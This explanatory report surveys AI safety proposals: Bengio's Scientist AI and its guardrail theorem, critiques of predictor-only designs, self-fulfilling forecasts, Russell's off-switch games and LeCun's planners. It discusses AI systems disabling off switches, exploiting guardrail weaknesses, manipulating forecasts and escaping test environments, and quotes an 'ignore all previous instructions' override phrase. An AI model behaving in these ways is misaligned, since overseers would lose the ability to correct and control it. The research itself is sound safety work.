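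Labels alone would not be enough, because a system could learn a lot about what people say without learning much about the world. During training, the system must therefore also treat the truth of each claim as a possible reason someone made it. If a drug works, for example, that one fact could explain a trial result, a doctor's letter and a patient's post. Bengio and colleagues expect such shared facts to explain the data better than a separate explanation for each remark would.

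They list requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm that meets them. This is a large gap, because the software would have to process an enormous amount of text and decide what counts as a measurement or a proof. They allow for rare errors but say that systematic attacks on the process could still succeed. They also plan to train the network from scratch, because an existing language model would already have learned from unsorted text.

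The second step is to train this network, called the Predictor, towards a Bayesian posterior. A posterior is the probability that a statement deserves after one combines a starting estimate (the "prior") with the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of products of some kind are safe and a company announces that its product is safe. If companies make this announcement for 99% of safe products and 90% of unsafe ones, the posterior probability that the product is safe is

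0.7 × 0.99 / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.72.

The announcement hardly changes the estimate, because the company would probably have made it anyway. Suppose the product then passes a laboratory test that 95% of safe products and only 10% of unsafe ones pass. The probability that it is safe rises to about 0.96.

The Predictor should answer any clearly stated question by averaging the answers of many possible causal models of the world. Its prior covers a huge range of these models and favours those with shorter descriptions. Its posterior gives more weight to models that explain the data well. If two theories fit the data equally well, the Predictor should average them rather than seek an experiment to decide between them.

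Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so developers would train the network to approximate it, using a measure of error, the "loss", that reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest because they depend on the evidence and not on their effects. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

The third requirement, consequence invariance, is meant to stop the Predictor from learning to make its own predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly for Brazil. If developers rewarded a system whenever its published forecasts came true, it could learn to do something similar. Consequence invariance requires developers to fix the dataset before training and never to reward, adjust or select a Predictor because of what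 its answers cause. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, as well as releasing several versions and keeping whichever forecasts best after deployment. Developers can still record later events as ordinary data for a future training run.

The Predictor still has to understand the effects of its own answers. If depositors would withdraw their money after a forecast that their bank will fail, but not after a forecast that it will survive, either forecast could come true. During training, developers would ask what would happen if the system gave a particular answer, treating that answer as an outside intervention. When several answers would prove right, separate code would choose between them by rules that people can inspect.

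The formal definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry. If the prior treats some possible futures as equally likely, training must treat a Predictor the same way as a version of it with those futures' labels swapped, so training can't favour one of them over another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves left or right partly at random and partly in response to forecasts. A Predictor with this symmetry could not steer the number to +5 from both sides, because swapping left and right would turn the target into −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, which the swap leaves unchanged, so the protection depends on which symmetries exist.

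They require this property of the training process, not of every half-trained Predictor, because a half-trained Predictor will naturally make lopsided errors. They concede that the property is hard to test from behaviour alone. An inspector enforcing such a rule would therefore need access to the training objective, the network's update method and the developers' process for choosing the final version.

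A fourth component, the Explainer, helps with hard questions. It generates statements that might bear on the answer, the Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over several sets of them. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might generate a sketch of a proof. Misleading statements don't make the system unsafe as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly let an untrusted AI write a proof if a trusted program checks it, although the Predictor is much more complicated than their checker, which is a few hundred lines of code.

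Ordinary code, called the scaffold, surrounds these components and controls which questions they receive, whether the system uses tools and what it releases. Any goals the system needs belong in this code, where people can audit them. The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes a software patch, the Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw and whether it will interrupt an essential service, and the scaffold applies limits that people set in advance.

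### One query through the system

In an example from LawZero, a user submits the claim that steps X, Y and Z would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor treats the claim as a hypothesis about chemistry, for which the Explainer may suggest relevant reactions, and estimates a 55% chance that it is true.

Before releasing that figure, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a designated harm if the user receives it, and for the probability of the same harm if the user receives nothing. Suppose the first is 30%. LawZero doesn't give a number for the second, but suppose it is 1%. Releasing the figure would then multiply the odds of harm by about 42, from 1:99 to 3:7. The guardrail uses the natural logarithm of the odds, which would rise by about 3.7. If the designers had set the limit at 0.7, roughly a doubling of the odds, the scaffold would withhold the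 55% and return "noprediction".

If a user added "ignore all previous instructions", the system would record only that someone wrote those words. LawZero therefore expects familiar tricks to work less well, but says the question needs more study. The guardrail also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is safer than giving it. This may not hold when a doctor urgently needs the answer to treat a poisoned patient, and Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to a separate analysis.

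The same Predictor supplies both the answer and the estimate of harm. If it had estimated the risk from releasing the toxin answer at 1% instead of 30%, the scaffold would have released the answer.

### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce a Predictor whose errors let serious harm past the guardrail. Designers choose a harmful event, H, and a limit, *A*<sub>safe</sub>. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than *A*<sub>safe</sub>, compared with never answering. The increase is calculated using the ideal posterior, so a hazard that the evidence gives no hint of would not make a Predictor count as dangerous, even if it killed people.

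The argument for rarity is that serious harm usually requires many errors in the same direction. Suppose the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot and H is severe harm to 100 users, each of whom must pass through 100 critical moments. The Predictor would have to underestimate the risk 10,000 times. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

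A fair comparison has to be between Predictors of similar accuracy, so all possible Predictors are sorted into bands by loss. Two Predictors in the same band have about the same total error but may make their mistakes on different questions. Most patterns of mistakes have nothing to do with H, and only a tiny share should allow H.

The main result, Theorem 5.26, states that at every step of training

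probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band under the random settings from which training starts. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous at the start, and training could make them at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because the overall probability is an average over the bands. Showing that the two numbers are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

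The wider safety case rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity at the start | Dangerous Predictors are a tiny share of every loss band | A geometric argument, not yet established for specific harms |
| No large enrichment | Training doesn't make them much more common within a band | Training contains no direct signal that favours harm |
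| Consequence invariance | Developers never train or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers | Rules about the training process, though their exact relation to the formal definition remains unsettled |
| A neutral target | Nobody has arranged the prior or the data to steer the posterior towards harm | A judgment that this is unlikely by accident; deliberate attacks are out of scope |
| An adequate guardrail | Even the ideal posterior adds no more than the permitted risk over a whole deployment | Someone must check or assume this for each deployment |

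The inequality requires only the enrichment condition, which includes a technical requirement that training never reach a kind of Predictor that was impossible at the start. Rarity makes the result useful, and consequence invariance is a reason to expect little enrichment. Developers must also include enough questions about harm in training, or the overall loss could be low even if the Predictor answers the guardrail's questions badly.

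The assumption about the guardrail could fail if each answer adds an acceptable risk but thousands of answers together add far too much. If the ideal posterior were dangerous for this reason, training the Predictor to match it more closely would not help.

A simpler argument does not need the condition on enrichment, but it applies only in the limit of unlimited computation. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the ideal posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor should become safe too. Developers have to stop training before they reach that limit, and Theorem 5.26 is meant to cover the imperfect Predictors they would have.

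### Forty errors with one cause

How rare dangerous Predictors are depends heavily on whether their errors have a common cause. Suppose some harm requires 40 underestimates, each with a probability of 0.1. If they are independent, the chance of all 40 is 10<sup>−40</sup>. But if a single flaw with a probability of 0.01 would cause all 40, the chance is at least 0.01.

Such a flaw could be as simple as a Predictor learning a meaning of "harm" that leaves out slow emotional damage, which could make it misjudge every critical moment in the chatbot's conversations. Neural networks generalise by using the same internal features for many questions, so related errors should occur together fairly often.

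The "no large enrichment" assumption is meant to rule out the possibility that training creates this flaw. If dangerous Predictors made up 10<sup>−40</sup> of every band at the start and 0.01 of one band after training, *C*<sub>bad</sub> would have to be at least 10<sup>38</sup>. The theorem would still be true, because it requires only that *C*<sub>bad</sub> be finite, but it could not guarantee a probability below 0.01. If the flaw were already common at the start, the rarity assumption would fail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that rarity can break down if the harmful errors lie in directions where a Predictor can vary widely with little effect on its loss.

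They reply that a mistaken meaning should conflict with other evidence. A Predictor that had learned the wrong meaning of "harm" would probably give inconsistent answers when someone rephrased a question or asked what followed from it, and training would penalise the inconsistency. If the meaning remained unclear, a well-trained Predictor should be uncertain, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

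This reply works well against crude misunderstandings, but a narrow misunderstanding could be consistent across all these questions and add little to the loss. Consequence invariance removes one reason training would select for the flaw, but it doesn't show that training will rarely produce it by accident. And if the data led the ideal posterior to make the same mistake, the Predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem.

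### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem covers only harm that comes from the Predictor's own misalignment. It excludes deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor and uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computing power. It also excludes agents built on top of the Predictor, which LawZero is now researching, and groups of Predictors that interact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". Because misuse remains possible, Fornasiere and colleagues say that access to Scientist AI will need to be restricted and regulated.

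Designers also still have to define harm, the same problem that makes safety proofs so difficult to specify. Bengio and colleagues concede that finding a definition that withstands optimisation would arguably already solve alignment. They think a rougher definition is enough here, because the Predictor's training does not reward it for causing or avoiding harm. This is an advantage over training an agent to maximise a safety score. The advantage would be smaller if the guardrail supervised a separate agent that could search for harmful plans the definition missed.

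The 2026 paper reports no experiments but proposes several, such as checking whether a Predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X", and whether its answers stay consistent under translation. Researchers could also train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed some. The paper also suggests retraining an existing language model on contextualized data, which could show whether the method improves safety and reasoning before anyone builds a full system from scratch.

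Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that LawZero was testing each component at increasing scales. LawZero will need evidence about capability as well as safety. Bengio and colleagues argue that their Predictor could predict as well as a standard language model with the same network architecture, data and computing power, but they have not tested this.

Scientist AI would probably not yet meet the standard that Bengio proposed to the Security Council, which would require developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it. To meet it for a full-scale Predictor, LawZero would need at least a working method of contextualization and much better evidence that training does not produce shared flaws.

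## Whether a system built only to predict stays that way

Scientist AI is the latest of several proposals for a powerful AI that informs people and leaves them to act. Critics have argued since at least 2012 that such a system could become an agent during training, give answers that cause the same harm an agent would, or become part of an agent that someone else builds.

### Tools, oracles and agents

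In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His argument, which a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky wrote that tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, whereas an agent carries out the action. Because the tool is not instructed to choose a summary that maximises anything, he saw no reason to expect the summary to deceive. He thought AGI would probably work as a tool by default, because most software already did.

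Yudkowsky replied that the phrase "just make suggestions" doesn't specify a design. Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move is a search through billions of positions, so a useful explanation has to leave out nearly everything, and programmers need a criterion for what to keep. If they score explanations by how good the resulting outcomes are, the program may choose a false one that leads the user to do something beneficial. This makes Karnofsky's second step harder than it looks, but it doesn't show that every tool has goals, because programmers could instead train the explainer on a fixed set of good explanations, without scoring its effect on users.

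Other researchers started from a more pessimistic assumption. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and they found even this hard to control. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suppose that the oracle is a superintelligent, reward-maximising agent and that some possible answer would persuade people to release it. One of their remedies is to let it choose only from a short list of harmless answers. The list has to stay short. Even if every 5-bit message is safe, two oracles that each supply half of a 10-bit answer could together produce a dangerous one. Karnofsky objected that a tool, in his sense, is not a trapped agent.

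Agents have a commercial advantage over tools because customers want things done. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that agents will also be more intelligent, because an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers. The best agent must therefore do at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

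That proof is about performance and does not settle questions of safety. Gwern also defines action broadly, including a network's choice of which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to compute. A network can make such choices without any preference about the outside world, and Bengio's rules would allow them, because the rules forbid only training that depends on the real-world effects of the system's answers. Gwern's argument threatens Scientist AI only where it concerns outward actions, such as running an experiment and learning from the result.

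### Agents by accident

A predictor could also become an agent without anyone intending it. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that this is very unlikely. He measures agency by how reliably a system achieves goals in spite of chance and opposition, and illustrates it with the board game Go. If about one move in 100 is good enough and a player must find 100 of them in a row, a player who moves at random succeeds with probability

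0.01<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>−200</sup>.

That is about 664 bits when expressed as a logarithm, which Bengio uses as a score for agency. As this score rises, the share of all possible predictors that would bias their answers to achieve a goal shrinks exponentially, so he expects training not to produce such a predictor unless something steers it towards one.

Go is an awkward example for him, though, because, as Gwern notes, DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, to predict moves in human games. This made it a strong player before anyone rewarded it for winning. Training had found one of those extraordinarily rare strategies because the people in the data were trying to win. Similarly, GPT-3 learned to play the part of agents by predicting text. The rarity of agents among random predictors is therefore little comfort if the training data are full of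 agents to imitate.

Bengio's answer is contextualization, which should teach the system to explain people's behaviour rather than reproduce it. So his claim about exponentially small volumes depends on a process that LawZero has not yet fully worked out.

Bengio and colleagues also consider whether the network might develop a hidden process that has its own goals and gives coherent explanations while distorting a few safety-critical answers. This is a version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (the "ELK" in Bengio's title), which is how to get a model to report what it internally represents as true. They reply that such a process would either show up in the statements the Explainer generates or have to sustain a pattern of errors that training penalises. They concede that beliefs the system can't express in words might go undetected in those statements. Asked after his talk what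 might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the system's internal statements might drift from ordinary language. He has arguments against this but could not completely rule it out.

### Answers that are dangerous plans

Even a predictor with no goals might give an answer that is dangerous to follow. *Tools want to become agents* describes a case in which someone requests the best plan for achieving a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anyone else, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge or to build another agent. The system could give this answer without any desire for power, because the plan could really be the most effective one.

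Karnofsky would reply that the user can read the plan and reject it. That works for a driving route, but less well for a plan of 10,000 steps that nobody fully understands. Gwern also points out that people check a system's answers less as they come to trust it. A summary of the plan might also omit a drawback that matters to people, because the user didn't mention it in the question.

Scientist AI has a better defence, because its Predictor doesn't write plans. It only estimates the probability that statements such as "these steps would cure this disease" are true, and its answers still have to pass the guardrail. The guardrail should reject a plan that includes building an uncontrolled agent, if the designers' definition of harm covers what the agent might later do. But a person or a program still has to propose the plan. If a person does, the system is close to a very good scientific adviser.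 If software generates a million plans and keeps the one with the highest estimated chance of success, the software is optimising, and safety depends on the guardrail catching any harmful plan the search finds.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Forecasts can change the events they are about. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability, *p*, that a bank will suffer a run. There are two outcomes, a run or no run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. The actual probability of a run is then

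*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after people have read it, and this formula has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. A predictor could honestly give any of the three, but most of the bank's customers would much prefer 10%.

Now suppose developers reward the AI for accuracy, using the quadratic score. This is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who can't influence events gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs. The expected scores work out as follows:

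| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The AI gets its best score by forecasting that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly dishonest, since the true chance is 94.6%, and it makes the bank's collapse very likely. The AI can prefer it without any ill will towards the bank, because events with a probability near 0 or 1 are easier to predict, and publishing the forecast pushes the chance of a run closer to 1. Under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the best forecast in this example is also a high chance of a run, about 97%.

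Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is not specific to one formula. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, apart from forecasts that rule out some outcome completely. For questions with two outcomes and limited influence, one can design a scoring rule that brings the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

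Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to reward the oracle only when nobody sees its answer. The system occasionally, at random, hides the answer from everyone, and software later checks it against what happened. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Influencing readers can't increase its reward, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer.

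The drawback is that people do read the forecasts, which can make them wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a forecast became public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the network forecast 6, publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right, but only because publishing it would have raised the profit by three quarters. The oracle avoids manipulation, but it predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which differs slightly from what happens when people do.

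Scientist AI's Predictor would have no such incentive, because its training ignores the effects of its answers. When someone wants a forecast to publish, the scaffold searches for a value *q* that the Predictor would still give as its forecast if *q* were published. In the bank example, the scaffold would find all three fixed points and choose one using a rule the designers had written.

But the forecast still influences the bank, and whoever writes the rule decides in which direction. With a single bank, most people would accept the rule "choose the fixed point with the lowest chance of a run". For a forecast about an election or a war, the rule would have to rank whole futures, and people would disagree about the ranking. Having that disagreement over readable code is better than leaving the choice inside a network, but the system as a whole no longer just describes the world.

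Self-fulfilling forecasts can also arise without any incentive. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly retrained a simple forecaster on the rate of bank runs that followed its last forecast. By the formula above, a first forecast of 50% would drift down to 10%, while a first forecast of 70% would drift up to 90%. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record the effects of one Predictor's answers in the dataset for the next, so they have to rely on the Predictor learning to treat its forecasts as causes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests an easy test of a related bias. Researchers tell a model that they will do whatever it predicts, ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be, and see whether it favours simple experiments. They then repeat the question after telling it they will ignore the answer.

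### Learning causes without acting

Some critics accept that a passive predictor might be safe but expect it to be poor at science. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, and 80% of them recover, compared with 40% of the others. The drug may double the chance of recovery, or it may do nothing and doctors may give it to patients with milder illness. Both explanations fit the records, but if everyone took the drug, recoveries would rise to 80% under the first and stay at 60% under the second. More records of the same kind won't show which is right, so someone has to give the drug to patients chosen at random.

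The objection is right that experiments are often necessary, but the predictor need not perform them. Scientific papers contain the results of a huge number of experiments, and a system can learn causes by reading about them, as students do. The order of events also rules out many explanations. Bengio compares his system to a theoretical scientist, who tries to explain the data and leaves planning experiments for later. Karnofsky similarly answered in 2012 that a tool short of data could report what data would be useful to collect and why.

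When nobody has tested a question, choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some dose on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers want to find this dose to within 0.001. They will need roughly 1,000 tests if they pick doses at random, but only about ten if they always test the middle of the remaining range. Gwern cites savings of this kind as a reason to expect agents to learn faster.

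A passive predictor can provide most of the same saving if someone else uses its probabilities to choose the next test. That person can include each new result as context in the next question instead of retraining the system after every experiment. The main drawback is delay, which could be small when a trial takes a year and large when a robot could run a thousand tests overnight.

The objection is stronger for skills than for facts. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip. A dataset of random movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that learned only from it would have nothing to imitate or explain. It would need to try a movement, see what happened and improve on it. A law that allowed only predictors might therefore do a lot of harm to robotics but little to medicine.

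### Predictors inside a loop that acts

Under Karnofsky's definition, a programmer turns a tool into an agent by replacing "summarise this action" with "do it". The programmer can then feed the result back in as new data and run the program again. Keeping the predictor itself free of goals would not prevent this change. Karnofsky accepted that people might make it to gain power quickly, and said security measures were the way to stop them.

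MIRI's side of the debate now argues instead that engineers can't make AIs come out as docile tools, because training for effectiveness tends to make them more driven. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this case with examples including OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which Bengio rejects because he also thinks it tends to make AIs more driven. The example therefore supports his diagnosis at least as well as it counts against his design.

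Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be agentic as a whole even if its Predictor is not, as when the Predictor serves as the guardrail for an untrusted agent.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he could have communicated the idea better, because he had put so much emphasis on predictors that are not agents when the world is demanding agents. After the guardrail, the next step in his programme is an agentic Scientist AI with "the same kind of safety guarantees". It would choose actions using the Predictor's estimates of how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He also mentioned modifying how the Predictor is trained, but gave no details.

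Suppose one action has a 90% chance of achieving the user's goal and a 5% chance of serious harm, while another has an 80% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of harm. With a 1% limit on the chance of harm, the agent would take the second. The agent's goals would be explicit, and nobody would have rewarded the Predictor for achieving them.

The existing guarantee may not carry over. The safety case for the Predictor relies on training not selecting for harmful errors, but an agent that searches through many actions can select for them itself. If the Predictor wrongly clears one harmful action in 10,000, a search through 100,000 harmful actions would find about ten that pass, and the agent might prefer one of them because it achieves the goal so well. Bengio recognised a version of this problem in his 2025 talk, saying that developers would have to design agents that don't exploit weaknesses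 in the guardrail.

The mathematics for the agent also appears to be unpublished. Bengio told Wiblin in April that he hadn't "put out the math yet", and the July paper supplied it only for the Predictor. For now, the claim that an agent can have similar guarantees depends on Bengio's description of unpublished work.

If he is right, the case for allowing only non-agentic systems becomes much weaker, because a ban on agents would also ban the system he hopes to build. He had always qualified that position. His 2023 proposal made an exception for agents with a safety proof, and in the interview he suggested a treaty under which countries would use Scientist AI "or whatever else we have strong assurances for". The remaining case is for a narrower rule, that an agent's goals should be ones people have written down, not ones it picked up in training. This rule would be harder to enforce than a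 ban on agents, because an inspector can see whether a system acts but would have to examine its training to find out where its goals came from.

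## Allowing agents only if their objectives have built-in limits

Some researchers would allow agents if the procedure they use to choose actions has built-in limits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants machines that are uncertain what people want and have to learn it from them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wants machines with goals and safety limits that people have fixed in advance. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply to Bengio's proposal, in which he called his own recommendation "the exact opposite of Yoshua's". He wrote that AI systems should have goals, and that engineers should design them to do nothing except pursue those goals within guardrails.

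### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell starts from the fact that people are bad at writing down objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats his example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and so does best by dumping out the same dirt and cleaning it up over and over. The paper instead proposes what is now often called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, based on preferences that only the human knows. The robot should help satisfy those preferences without adopting them as its own. If it learns that its owner wants breakfast, for example, it should make breakfast for the owner rather than want breakfast itself.

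*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the three principles behind this design. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The uncertainty matters most when someone wants to turn the machine off. Russell (2017) argued in workshop slides that a robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its off switch. His example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off. The robot has this incentive even without a survival instinct.

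Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, worked out when uncertainty removes that incentive. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the robot doesn't know which. Acting at once yields

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

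on average, and switching off yields 0. A person who never errs will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best to leave the switch alone.

The person's decision is valuable because it carries information. If the person merely tossed a coin, deferring would yield 1, which is worse than acting. More generally, if the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring yields

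0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which beats acting only when *e* is below 0.4. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect person | Error rate above which the robot prefers to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

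In this game, a robot that thinks the action is probably good will defer only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more optimistic model of human error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. But even in this model, a robot that is certain the action is good has no reason to defer if there is any chance that the person will wrongly stop it.

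### When the uncertainty runs out

MIRI bases its main objection on that last row. A robot in an assistance game is supposed to learn what people want, and the more it learns, the less reason it has to let anyone stop it. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that if the robot can learn about people's preferences from a source other than their decisions, it might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

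Russell and his co-authors think deference should sometimes disappear. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They also point out that knowing what someone wants doesn't mean knowing all the relevant facts. A robot might know that its owner wants a safe dinner but not know that the mushrooms are poisonous. If the owner might know, the robot still has a reason to ask.

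They see the danger as an overconfident robot, so designers need to represent its uncertainty accurately. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because an underconfident robot is ineffective. In their simulations, strengthening the robot's incentive to defer reduced its effectiveness more when it had more actions to choose from.

This is a good reply if the robot's confidence is justified, but people want an off switch mainly for when it isn't. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI, supposedly built to optimise human preferences, that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to listen to people about the colour, but not about whether they want the paperclips.

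*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical version. A machine can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error that causes the machine to value the bad outcome at +54. A faulty machine gambles whatever anyone tells it, because it values both outcomes of the gamble above 1. In 5% of all cases the machine is faulty and the gamble goes badly, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however wisely the person gives instructions.

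An off switch doesn't help if the faulty machine can choose whether to obey it. An instruction to shut down only reveals which kind of gamble the machine faces, and it would take either kind. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can ask for the safe option and shut down any machine that gambles. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases where the machine works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

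The solution fails again if the machine can find a way to avoid the switch. Programmers could reward it for shutting down, but if the reward is large, even a machine that works properly will shut itself down. If they set the reward equal to what the machine would otherwise expect to gain, the result depends on trivial details. The machine will let people use the switch if avoiding it would leave the machine slightly worse off, but not if avoiding it would leave the machine slightly better off.

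Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something like one small verified module, not on the programmers getting all of a machine's beliefs about human values right. TurnTrout, a pseudonymous researcher who reviewed Russell's book *Human Compatible*, similarly worries that the approach needs one component after another to be "right enough". *Human Control* (2023) supports this worry. It proves that a machine of this kind will obey if certain conditions hold, including that people never request an unnecessary shutdown, but warns that the machine can often fail to obey otherwise.

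A rule based on Russell's design would therefore have to require that the machine be uncertain about the right things, including whether its programmers made a mistake, and an inspector would have to check this. Exact reasoning about every possible set of human values is intractable, so any real system would use approximations, and the inspector would have to judge those too.

### LeCun's planner

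LeCun (2023) set out his alternative, which he calls objective-driven AI, in a series of slides. The system plans in a loop:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. A module called the actor imagines a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the state it would lead to.
3. A task objective measures how far that state is from the goal.
4. Guardrail objectives, which are "immutable", add a cost if the prediction includes something dangerous.
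5. The actor tries other sequences and carries out the one with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a household robot has to carry hot soup to the table, and a child is playing on the direct route. Suppose also that the direct route has a task cost of 2 and a longer detour has a task cost of 5. A guardrail adds 100 to the cost of any plan that brings hot liquid within a metre of a person. This raises the direct route's total cost to 102, so the robot takes the detour. It doesn't need to have been trained on this situation, as long as its world model can predict where the soup and the child will be.

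The guardrail in this example is only a penalty, which an important enough task could outweigh. If the detour had a task cost of 150, the robot would walk past the child. In his reply to Bengio, LeCun describes guardrails as constraints that the system *must* obey, which would rule out the direct route however high the detour's task cost. The stricter version is safer, but it sometimes leaves the robot with no permitted plan, so designers also have to specify a harmless way to do nothing.

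LeCun thinks language models can't offer this kind of safety. He argues in his slides (LeCun, 2024) that they are "not controllable" because they produce an answer one piece at a time, and each piece might make the answer wrong. If the errors were independent, even a small risk per piece would make a long answer almost certain to be wrong. This assumes that a model never repairs a mistake, but the agents that write proofs in Lean do repair theirs, so the argument no longer looks convincing.

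LeCun makes a better argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. A pure language model doesn't search for an answer that satisfies a condition. Developers have to train it on examples of good answers, and there will always be prompts that the examples don't cover. This is why he wants systems that are safe "by design" and not by fine-tuning, as he said in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

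But LeCun also acknowledges that some systems, which he calls "no longer pure LLMs", have a language model write many candidate answers and a second network pick the best. A company could make the second network reject dangerous candidates, which would be a crude version of his planner. His argument is therefore strong against relying on a language model alone, but much weaker against using one inside a larger system.

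### What AMI Labs has built

LeCun left Meta to build such systems at a new company, AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). AMI Labs says its models will let agents plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails", and lists industrial control, robotics and healthcare among their uses. In September 2026 one of its vice-presidents, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing product plans (ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026).

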